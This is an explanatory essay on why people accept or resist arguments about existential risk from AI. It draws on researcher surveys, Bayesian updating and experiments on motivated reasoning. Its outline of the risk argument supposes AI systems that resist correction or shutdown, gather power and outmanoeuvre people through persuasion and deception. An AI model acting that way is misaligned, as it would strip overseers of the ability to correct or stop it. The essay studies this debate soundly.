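# Why people resist arguments about AI risk, and what changes their minds

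## The argument over AI risk and what counts as resistance to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about it for years before politicians, company heads and newspapers joined in. Among people who have heard much the same arguments, skeptics still rate the risk as low and the concerned rate it as substantial. Members of each group attribute the other's views to causes such as money, group loyalty or simple unfamiliarity. Whether the disagreement needs such an explanation depends on what the argument is and how much it should change a reasonable person's mind.

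### The case in five steps

Writers on the subject usually describe two routes to catastrophe. People might use AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Or AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and people might be unable to stop them. The literature gives more attention to this loss of control, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning behind it roughly like this:

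1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got what he asked for, including inedible food.
2. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system that stays in operation, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged is more likely to achieve that goal, whatever it is.
3. AI may come to exceed human abilities by a wide margin, perhaps quickly, if AI systems become good at improving AI systems.
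4. When people notice that a system is not doing what they meant and try to correct it or switch it off, the system will work against them, because correction would stop it from reaching its goal.
5. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion would win that contest, and people would not regain control.

Some popular objections don't dispute any of the five steps. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as biased algorithms, could be right even if every step were true. Objections that do address the steps tend to dispute the last ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to an imagined doomsday computer by saying that people should simply not build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the machines off (he has since said he worries about AI, mainly its malicious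 use). Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, and so would have a reason to keep them alive. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this underestimates what a superintelligence could get by trading, persuading and deceiving.

Surveys of AI researchers also suggest that skeptics most often reject the step where a capable system with a badly specified goal takes power from people and keeps it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. Yet when the same team showed 1,322 researchers a statement by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which combines the difficulty of specifying goals with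 the usefulness of resources and survival, only 14% said it pointed to no real problem or an unimportant one, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The conclusion about skeptics is an inference from researchers in general, since the survey did not single skeptics out.

### How far researchers differ

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran that survey in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, offered them $50 each, and heard from 2,778, or 15%. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. For one of these, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large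 numbers.

The other two wordings went to different, randomly chosen respondents. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and brought the mean to 14.4%. Naming human inability to control AI as the cause raised the median to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. This is logically odd, because losing control is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined.

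Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. In the autumn of 2023, 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. AI has advanced a long way since then, so these answers are best read as a record of what respondents thought at the time.

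Other groups give very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before a public event at Harvard University. Some individuals give much higher numbers, up to 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL), used an open-ended question instead of asking for a number. They emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 completed surveys. The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand, putting each under up to three headings. Malicious use came up most often, in 10.6% of replies, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and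 jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term danger. Karanam, who was the main coder of the replies, is a little more guarded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam writes that the 3% is not the full story, because a larger group (4.0%) wrote about the control of advanced AI or its alignment, which is the match between an AI system's goals and human values.

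### Why the two surveys give such different pictures

The median of 5% and the share of 3% measure different things, so both can be true of the same people. A researcher may put 5% on catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The UCL question also allowed only one main worry, so a danger that every researcher ranked second would have scored close to zero. Even the top topic received barely a tenth of the replies.

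AI Impacts provides a direct check on this, because it also showed 1,345 of its respondents a list of eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved. False information came top, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh, ranked by the share who chose "extreme". The two samples therefore put their worries in a broadly similar order, but AI Impacts also asked for a number on one item well down the list.

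Asking people for a number distorts their answers, because a person with no view has to write something, and 5% may mean little more than "I can't rule it out". P(doom) is slang for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Inside AI companies, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People also use "doom" to mean different things, including literal extinction, the collapse of civilization and a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has put the figure at 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who offers such an estimate is making "a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports.

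### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Early in 2024, newspapers reported the AI Impacts result as a 5% chance of extinction, and several researchers objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, had declined to take part. He said many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some told respondents to assume someone will build a machine better than people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior people and those eager to give their opinions were more likely to reply. Critics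 also pointed to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told the magazine that at least one survey ought to find out whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. She replied at greater length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few skeptics could have quit partway through in annoyance. Grace also says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team gains little by pleasing donors. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They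 are unlikely to have joined out of zeal, and their median estimate was also 5%.

That is fairly strong evidence that worried researchers didn't flood the sample. Response rates give some support to Mitchell's suspicion about junior people, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, but their views on extremely bad outcomes were close to everyone else's. Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the question on the overall impact of advanced AI, but not to the three extinction questions, which didn't assume that such AI would be built. The median answer was 5% on the overall question and on two of the three extinction questions.

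The 5% may be a habit of speech more than an estimate if people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same figure as everyone else. Grace answers that those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so reflection does not seem to lower the figure. She also discusses a result from Karger and colleagues (2023), who told one group about rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual format. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that a person who means 0.0001% would write 0 or 1 in the box rather than 5.

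She concedes that researchers' forecasts are unreliable and shift with the wording of the question. In the survey, for example, respondents put an even chance on machines outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but on machines being able to do all occupations only by 2116. She also concedes that many respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment or some other very bad outcome rather than literal extinction.

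The UCL survey also has weaknesses. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who opened the form, but the team analyzed replies from about 4% of the people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection. Neither survey can establish how probable a catastrophe is, but together they show that existential risk is rarely a researcher's main worry, and that in 2023 most researchers who had to give a probability of catastrophe did not put it near zero.

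### How far should an argument move someone?

Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a standard for judging anyone's reaction. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An argument can count as evidence, because people are more likely to find a good case for a true claim than for a false one. Suppose the case for existential risk has a likelihood ratio of 3, and three people with different starting views hear it for the first time.

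| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | about 3% | 2 points |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 3 to 3 | 50% | 25 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | about 96% | 6 points |

All three people have given the argument the weight it deserves, so a small change in someone's estimate is not in itself a sign of bias. Judging them by how many percentage points they moved would wrongly make the person at 1% seem closed-minded and the person at 25% seem admirably open.

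No change at all is not resistance either, if the person has heard the argument before. Their starting view already accounts for it, so hearing it again has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Ten independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 59,049, enough to convince almost anyone. AI Impacts lists ten arguments for existential risk from AI, but warns that they often do not rest on independent evidence and that some describe the same route to the same catastrophe. Similarly, then, someone who has accepted one of them has less reason to change their view on hearing the next.

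To update is to change a probability or an opinion after new evidence or argument. Resistance, then, means updating less than the evidence warrants, given one's starting view. A person at 25% who hears the argument above and ends at 30% has treated a ratio of 3 as if it were about 1.3. This person is resisting, despite remaining far more worried than the one who went from 1% to 3%. People who are already worried can also resist. Someone at 90% who hears a counterargument with a ratio of one third should fall to 75%, so stopping at 88% is resistance.

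Disagreement differs from resistance because a person can listen honestly to an argument and still reject it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses existential risk from AI as unfounded speculation, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the premises behind that verdict. One is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, which amounts to a very low starting probability. Another is that the claim is untestable, which implies that no evidence offered for it has a likelihood ratio far from 1. Both premises may be mistaken, but someone who holds them and still puts the risk near zero after hearing the case is reasoning consistently. More ordinary disagreement can have a similar basis, since people who doubt that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of task) is coming have little reason to fear it. In the UCL survey, about 5%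 of the researchers who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

The definition is incomplete because it takes the starting view as given. Someone who arrived at 1% by dismissing ten years of good evidence would still pass the test today by moving to 3%.

People have long explained disbelief by its motive. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot think. Turing thought this too flimsy to need refuting and suggested that people who held it needed consolation. Psychologists would now call it motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The motive was easy to identify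 in this case because Turing had worded the objection himself and included the motive in it.

In practice, skeptics and people concerned about AI risk both give reasons for their views, and an observer who suspects resistance rarely has the numbers to prove it. Few people have written down a probability before they hear the argument. A figure they supply on request may shift with the wording, and a survey that records answers in wide bands can miss a move from 1% to 3%. The argument's true strength is even harder to know, because that is what the two sides dispute. If a skeptic moves from 1% to 2%, an observer who thinks the argument deserves a likelihood ratio of 10 would have expected about 9% and will think the skeptic is closed-minded, while an observer who thinks it deserves a ratio of 2 will think the skeptic updated correctly.

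## How motives shape the way people weigh evidence about AI

People can't usually believe something just because they would like it to be true. An engineer with shares in an AI company can't simply decide that AI is harmless, nor can a campaigner who has predicted disaster for years simply decide that it is coming. If motives affect what either of them believes, the effect must be indirect and happen while that person sincerely tries to follow the evidence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives an influential account of how this happens.

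### From a wish to a conclusion

Sometimes people only want the right answer, and sometimes they also want a particular answer. Kunda argues that both goals work by changing which memories and rules of thumb a person uses. When someone wants a particular answer, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The person hopes that a conclusion is true.
2. They search their memory for facts that support it, and may combine these into a new theory that supports it too.
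3. They choose their standards for judging evidence in the same way, so an unwelcome study has to pass tests that a welcome one escapes.
4. They accept the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. If they can't, they settle for a weaker version or give it up.

People don't notice that they are drawing on only part of what they know, so they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity". In a series of experiments Kunda reviews, researchers led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. In one experiment, those led to value introversion listed more introverted episodes from their own lives, and in another, such participants recalled these episodes more quickly. But the effect had limits, because in a further experiment extraverts still described themselves as much more extraverted than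 introverts did, whichever trait the researchers had led them to value.

In terms of Bayes' rule, a motive distorts the likelihood ratio that a person gives to each piece of evidence. Suppose two people both put existential risk from AI at 25%. Each reads an argument for the risk with a ratio of 3 and an argument against it with a ratio of one third. The arguments cancel out, so both people should stay at 25%. The first hopes that AI is safe, treats the worrying argument as if its ratio were only 1.3, accepts the reassuring one in full, and ends at about 13%. The second has staked a reputation on the danger, accepts the worrying argument in full, discounts the reassuring one to the same degree, and ends at about 43%, roughly 30 points higher.

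Wanting to be accurate can reduce such errors. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. They had to know this before they saw the information; telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgment, made no difference.

### Judging a study by its result

Biased assimilation is the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's view and to find fault with evidence that doesn't. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic experiment, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran in 1979. They recruited people with strong views for or against the death penalty and asked them to rate the quality of studies on whether it deters murder. The studies were realistic but invented, and came in two versions with identical methods. In one, the death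 penalty reduced murders, and in the other it increased them. On average, both supporters and opponents rated the research higher when the result agreed with them.

Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments of this general kind, with more than 18,000 American participants. The average correlation between how well information suited people's politics and how favorably they judged it was 0.245, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a modest effect, equivalent to about 6% of the variation in people's judgments. It was almost the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255). Yet when the team surveyed 951 visitors to a psychology website, both Democrats and Republicans thought the average member of the other party was much more biased than the average member of their own. These findings concern American party politics rather than AI, but they give little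 support to the view that only the other side of a debate is biased.

It is less clear that these experiments reveal a motive, because someone with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a doctor should suspect a thermometer that reads 45°C for a patient who looks healthy. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a claim and thinks a new study is as likely to be sound as flawed. Sound studies get the right answer nine times out of ten, and flawed ones get it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the reader should think the study 62% likely to be sound if it supports the claim and 26% likely if it contradicts it. The reader would therefore rate identical methods very differently depending on the result, even without caring what the answer is.

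Kunda acknowledges that critics in the 1970s could reinterpret all the existing research on motivated reasoning in much this way, and the problem remains. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) examine the two standard designs, in which researchers switch either a study's result or the political party that endorses a piece of information. They argue that the switch changes other things besides the motive, so researchers often can't tell which change affected people's reasoning. Ditto and colleagues agree that prior beliefs are notoriously hard to rule out as an explanation. They think prior beliefs are a less plausible explanation when people rate a study's quality than when they say how far it changed their minds, but the reader in the example above was rating quality.

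People who judge new evidence by their prior beliefs may still be biased, because they may have acquired those beliefs through motivated reasoning years ago. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that someone who holds a belief because they want it to be true will respond to new information much like someone who holds it on good evidence.

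### The motives people allege

People who worry about AI risk often suspect skeptics of protecting their income. Someone whose salary and shares depend on AI has a reason to hope it is safe. So does a researcher who takes pride in the work and doesn't want to think it endangers everyone. People with no connection to the industry may still recoil from the thought of their own death or their children's, or hope that AI will cure a disease that runs in the family.

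Income can affect people's views in more than one direction, though. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, faculty and students at Boston University, argued in a 2026 essay that the heads of AI companies probably believe their own extravagant forecasts, which are also good for business. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, has written that in a decade everyone may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. An executive gains financially from believing that AI will be enormously powerful, which is a premise of the argument for existential risk, and from believing that it will be safe, which contradicts the argument's conclusion.

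The essay is mainly about critics of AI. Kumar and colleagues argue that writers, artists and academics whose livelihoods and status are under threat have become too ready to accept weak arguments against the technology, such as the claim that its errors make it useless for serious work. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Critics of AI in general are not the same people as skeptics about existential risk. A translator losing work to AI might like to think that it is too unreliable to threaten anyone, but might equally like to think that it is dangerous enough to ban. Kumar and colleagues also stress that pointing to a motive doesn't refute an argument, and that these critics know a great deal about the institutions AI is affecting.

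Skeptics make similar allegations about people who worry about AI. Those who have predicted disaster in public may want to be proved right. They may belong to a community in which worry about AI is normal, and owe their status or funding to it. Members of the public may dislike change and welcome an argument that justifies the feeling.

In *tetlock on low ai xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants tried to explain why superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments on near-term world events, had given far lower estimates of extinction risk than AI specialists. One wrote that people who work on AI safety have a huge financial and status incentive to inflate the danger. Another answered that AI safety would be a very poor career choice for anyone who wanted to be rich and famous. The first reply to that was that safety researchers'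 job security and standing still depend on the risk being high. Someone then objected that such explanations are "so easy to vary". AI developers profit from playing the risk down, so they could be accused of bias just as easily, and so could people who warn about nuclear war or climate change.

Explaining beliefs by motives has a serious weakness. If an observer can find a motive for whatever a person believes, the motive doesn't show whether the belief is true or why the person holds it. For example, many people who worry about AI risk are also enthusiastic about technology and expect safe AI to cure diseases and perhaps postpone death. They would love to hear that AI is safe, so this motive should make them skeptical of the risk. An observer can reply that their wish to be right is stronger than their wish for a cure, but would need to measure both wishes to know.

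People's jobs can also match their beliefs without any motivated reasoning. Those who think the risk is high are more likely to go into AI safety, and those who think it is low are more likely to build AI.

Some writers have drawn up lists of general biases that might affect judgments of AI risk, most of which don't involve a wish at all. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote such a list in 2018. Psychologists had by then failed to reproduce many famous experiments on bias, so Critch chose effects that had held up well:

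- **Illusion of control:** people overestimate how much their own actions can determine an outcome.
- **Optimism bias:** people think that misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to their peers.
- **Escalation of commitment:** groups and individuals put more into a plan that is already failing.
- **Mere-exposure effect:** people come to like things that they see often.
- **Scope insensitivity:** people react in much the same way to problems of very different sizes.

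Critch worried that developers might trust a dangerous system because they had worked with it for a long time, or stick with a design that they couldn't make safe. A bias that replicates well in other settings is a better candidate for explaining people's views of AI than one that doesn't, but replication there doesn't show how much the bias affects those views. The direction of a bias can also be uncertain. Critch noted that scope insensitivity could make people overestimate a catastrophic risk as well as underestimate it. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) find the same ambiguity in the availability heuristic, the habit of relying on whatever comes to mind easily. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people may underestimate the chance of one, while people who have just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate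 it. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest experiments to find out which biases apply.

### The Utah experiments

Nathan Meikle ran some of the more direct tests at the University of Utah. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) reports six studies of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The studies tested two explanations for why people might misjudge AI, motivated reasoning and exponential growth bias. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps increasing by the same percentage.

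The bias itself was very large. Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, how much a $1 deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years. At 10% growth a year, 61% guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. At 100% growth, the dollar becomes about $1.05 million after 20 years. Among people given this version, 92% guessed too low, and the median error was $1.03 million.

It is harder to show that this affects what people expect from AI. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various tasks, including four that Meikle counted as already done, such as beating a professional at poker. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and 5% to 15% of people said "never", depending on the task. People had clearly missed some news, but that may have nothing to do with exponential growth.

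Laypeople expected advanced AI sooner than experts did, which goes against Meikle's prediction. If ordinary people underestimate exponential progress, they should expect it later. The laypeople gave even odds that machines could do most human professions by 2040, while AI experts gave the same odds for 2045. Laypeople also expected a computer to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation, by 2030, compared with 2040 for experts. The comparison is rough because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the 388 laypeople in 2017, but it doesn't support the idea that the public resists arguments about AI because people can't imagine fast progress.

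The other three experiments tested motivated reasoning by comparing people's agreement with more and less welcome predictions:

| Participants | Less welcome prediction | More welcome prediction | Average agreement, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 802 | Computers will far surpass humans | Computers will far surpass chimpanzees | 4.29 against 4.54 |
| 639 | AI will advance, with effects such as mass unemployment | AI will advance, with effects such as freedom to pursue one's passions | 3.66 against 4.15 |
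| 909 | Computers will replace people in nearly all jobs and cause poverty | Computers will help people in nearly all jobs and create prosperity | 3.48 against 4.09 |

In the chimpanzee experiment, participants chose how intelligent computers were compared with humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. The questionnaire then calculated where those answers would lead in 50 years. Someone who had said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans by then. People were slightly less willing to accept such results about humans than about chimpanzees. The gap was a quarter of a point overall, and more than half a point among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year.

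All three results fit motivated reasoning, but differences in prior beliefs could explain them about as well. Surpassing a chimpanzee is easier than surpassing a human, so a person with no feelings on the matter should find it more likely. Someone may expect AI to do most tasks but also expect new jobs to appear, and so find the prediction of mass unemployment less believable as well as less pleasant. In the experiment with 639 people, a third group read the predictions with no good or bad effects attached. Its average was 4.16, almost the same as for the pleasant version. So bad effects made people more doubtful, but good ones didn't make them more credulous.

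In the experiment on jobs, Meikle also varied the speed of progress. People were less ready to accept the outcome when growth was fast (3.63) than when it was slow (3.99). But in the fast version, computers would take over or assist with nearly all jobs by 2055, compared with 4516 in the slow version. It is reasonable to doubt the earlier date more. Meikle had also predicted that fast growth would make people especially likely to reject bad outcomes, but did not find this.

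*Unaware and Unaccepting*, which Meikle and Bonner published later, reports two experiments with several hundred Americans. They concluded that people reject the unpleasant implications of fast progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024). Meikle did not ask about extinction in the dissertation's experiments. The closest item was a prediction that computers would govern humans by 2080, and Meikle averaged the responses to it with those to three other unwelcome statements. A motive may therefore account for up to about half a point on a seven-point scale, on questions mostly about work and technology.

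### Telling a wish from a belief

*Of preferences and priors* reports four experiments with 4,010 people, some of whom judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its result. Their ratings couldn't depend on the result, so they served as a benchmark for the ratings of people who had already seen it. The researchers also analyzed what people wanted to be true separately from what they already believed, and found that each affected the ratings independently. This is better evidence for motivated reasoning than the classic experiment provides, and it also confirms that prior beliefs matter.

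Little and Nunnari used the order of information instead. Under Bayes' rule, order doesn't affect a person's final belief, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then by one half gives the same result as multiplying in the reverse order. A motive can make order matter, because it can affect how people read the evidence only if they acquire the motive before they read it.

In one experiment, Little and Nunnari showed people real American ballot proposals with endorsements from politicians and reasons for or against. An endorsement from a person's own party influenced their vote more than twice as much as a reason in favor did. But it had no more influence when people saw it before the reasons than after, so the researchers found no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons.

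In another experiment, Little and Nunnari told people to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side only after reading the information. In this group, people assigned to argue in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people assigned to argue against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having to argue a case may be enough to explain the 7%, but the extra 5 points suggest that people read the same information differently once they had a side to defend. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If the same is true of AI, company heads and campaigners who argue about the risk in public would be more prone to motivated reasoning than people who only read about the risk.

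Neither Meikle nor Little and Nunnari tested whether people who stand to make money from AI judge its risks differently. A survey comparing AI company staff with everyone else couldn't settle the question, because people who think AI is safe are more willing to work there. An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning the financial stake at random. Researchers could give some participants a bonus in shares of an AI company and others a bonus of equal value in an unrelated fund, and have everyone read the same balanced evidence about existential risk. Half of each group would learn about the bonus before reading and half afterwards. If learning early lowered the AI shareholders' risk estimates but not the other group's, prior beliefs couldn't explain the difference, because random assignment would have made the groups alike. Participants sometimes change their answers to fit what they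 think the researcher hopes to hear, but this demand effect couldn't easily explain the difference either, because everyone would know about their bonus before answering. Paying people to write a persuasive warning about AI would create the opposite motive.

However, a small bonus is a weaker motive than a career, and experimenters cannot randomly assign a fear of death or 20 years of public predictions. A design by Thaler, which Little and Nunnari describe, could test people who already have such motives. The researcher would ask a factual question whose answer people might want to be high or low, such as how often AI agents broke their instructions in a set of safety tests. Each participant would give the figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might or might not be truthful would then tell them that the real figure was higher or lower than their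 guess. Because they considered both equally likely, the direction of the message should not affect how much they trust it. In Thaler's experiments, people still tended to put more trust in messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. If AI developers put more trust in "lower" and safety campaigners in "higher", the difference would be evidence of what each group wanted to hear.

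## Rejection at first hearing and unfamiliarity with the arguments

People with no stake in AI can also reject the case for existential risk, sometimes within seconds of hearing it. In early 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and she couldn't help laughing. In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that many experts dismiss the idea nearly as quickly and often don't know the arguments for it. If he is right, skeptics mainly lack information, and a clear explanation should change many of their minds.

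### How an argument can fail before anyone examines it

Many people first met the idea of machines taking over in a film, and arguments about AI risk remind them of it. Screenwriters write about both possible and impossible things, so a prediction isn't much less likely to be true because it sounds like a plot. It is reasonable to trust a speaker less if they seem to have got the idea from a film, but their argument could still be right.

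Krueger thinks AI researchers had another reason to react this way. By 2012, several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and most researchers had turned to narrower tasks, such as driving, and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers thought the outsiders were ignorant and their worries were science fiction. Krueger had once assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry, but decided after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical. This is the impression of one researcher who is concerned about the risk.

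A listener may also mistake the argument for a weaker one. Someone hears that an AI system might resist a shutdown, takes this to mean that machines will become conscious and hate people, and replies that computers have no feelings. That may be a good reply to a claim about hatred, but the usual argument doesn't require feelings. A system could resist because it can't reach its goal while it is off. In terms of Bayes' rule, the listener has given the weaker argument a likelihood ratio of about 1 and hasn't yet judged the stronger one.

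Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, described a vaguer kind of dismissal in 2023. He thought few AI researchers had worked out why advanced AI would go well. Most, in his view, had thought little about it or saw reasons for both worry and comfort. They then assumed that things would go well by default and nothing had to change until the evidence of danger was overwhelming.

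Bensinger suggested that these researchers were confusing two kinds of caution, using an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. A cautious accountant forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic. Researchers who predict modest effects from AI because modest predictions sound sober are being cautious like the accountant, even though they are also responsible for the design, like the engineer.

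One reader replied that many researchers do have a reason, namely that they distrust abstract arguments without more direct evidence. Such a researcher thinks the argument provides almost no evidence either way, and doesn't assume that AI is safe. An observer could easily mistake this considered standard of evidence for default optimism. Bensinger was describing a general impression of the field and had no measurements that could distinguish the two.

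### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to measure how much experts know about the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Field also approached about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the survey.

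Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field noticed that answers to five of them tended to cluster into two outlooks, which the survey labels AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". The first three statements below belong to the "tool" outlook and the last two to the "agent" outlook.

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
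|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

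People with the "tool" outlook also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

These outlooks are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Field grouped statements that people answered in similar ways, not the people themselves. If 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think people overstate those risks, at least a fifth must agree with both. The averages for safety researchers seem to come from only seven people, since every average is a multiple of one seventh.

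Before respondents rated any statements, Field asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. This is the second of the five steps in the usual argument for existential risk, but 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.) The share with little or no knowledge was 33% for the alignment problem and 58% for scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

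Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

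### Does unfamiliarity cause skepticism?

A correlation of −0.23 is weak. It means knowledge of instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people answered the question about overstated risks. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.4.

The survey also measured whether people knew the names of ideas, and people may know an idea without knowing its name. One of the four machine learning terms was empirical risk minimization, the standard practice of adjusting a model to make as few errors as possible on its training data. Most machine learning researchers have done this many times, but 43% of respondents had little or no knowledge of the term. Similarly, 70% of the academics had little or no knowledge of the term instrumental convergence, but academics were almost as ready as safety researchers to accept that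 advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation. The two groups differed far more about whether people could turn such a system off. Many academics therefore seem to accept something close to the second step of the argument but reject a later one, and teaching them the term instrumental convergence wouldn't settle that disagreement.

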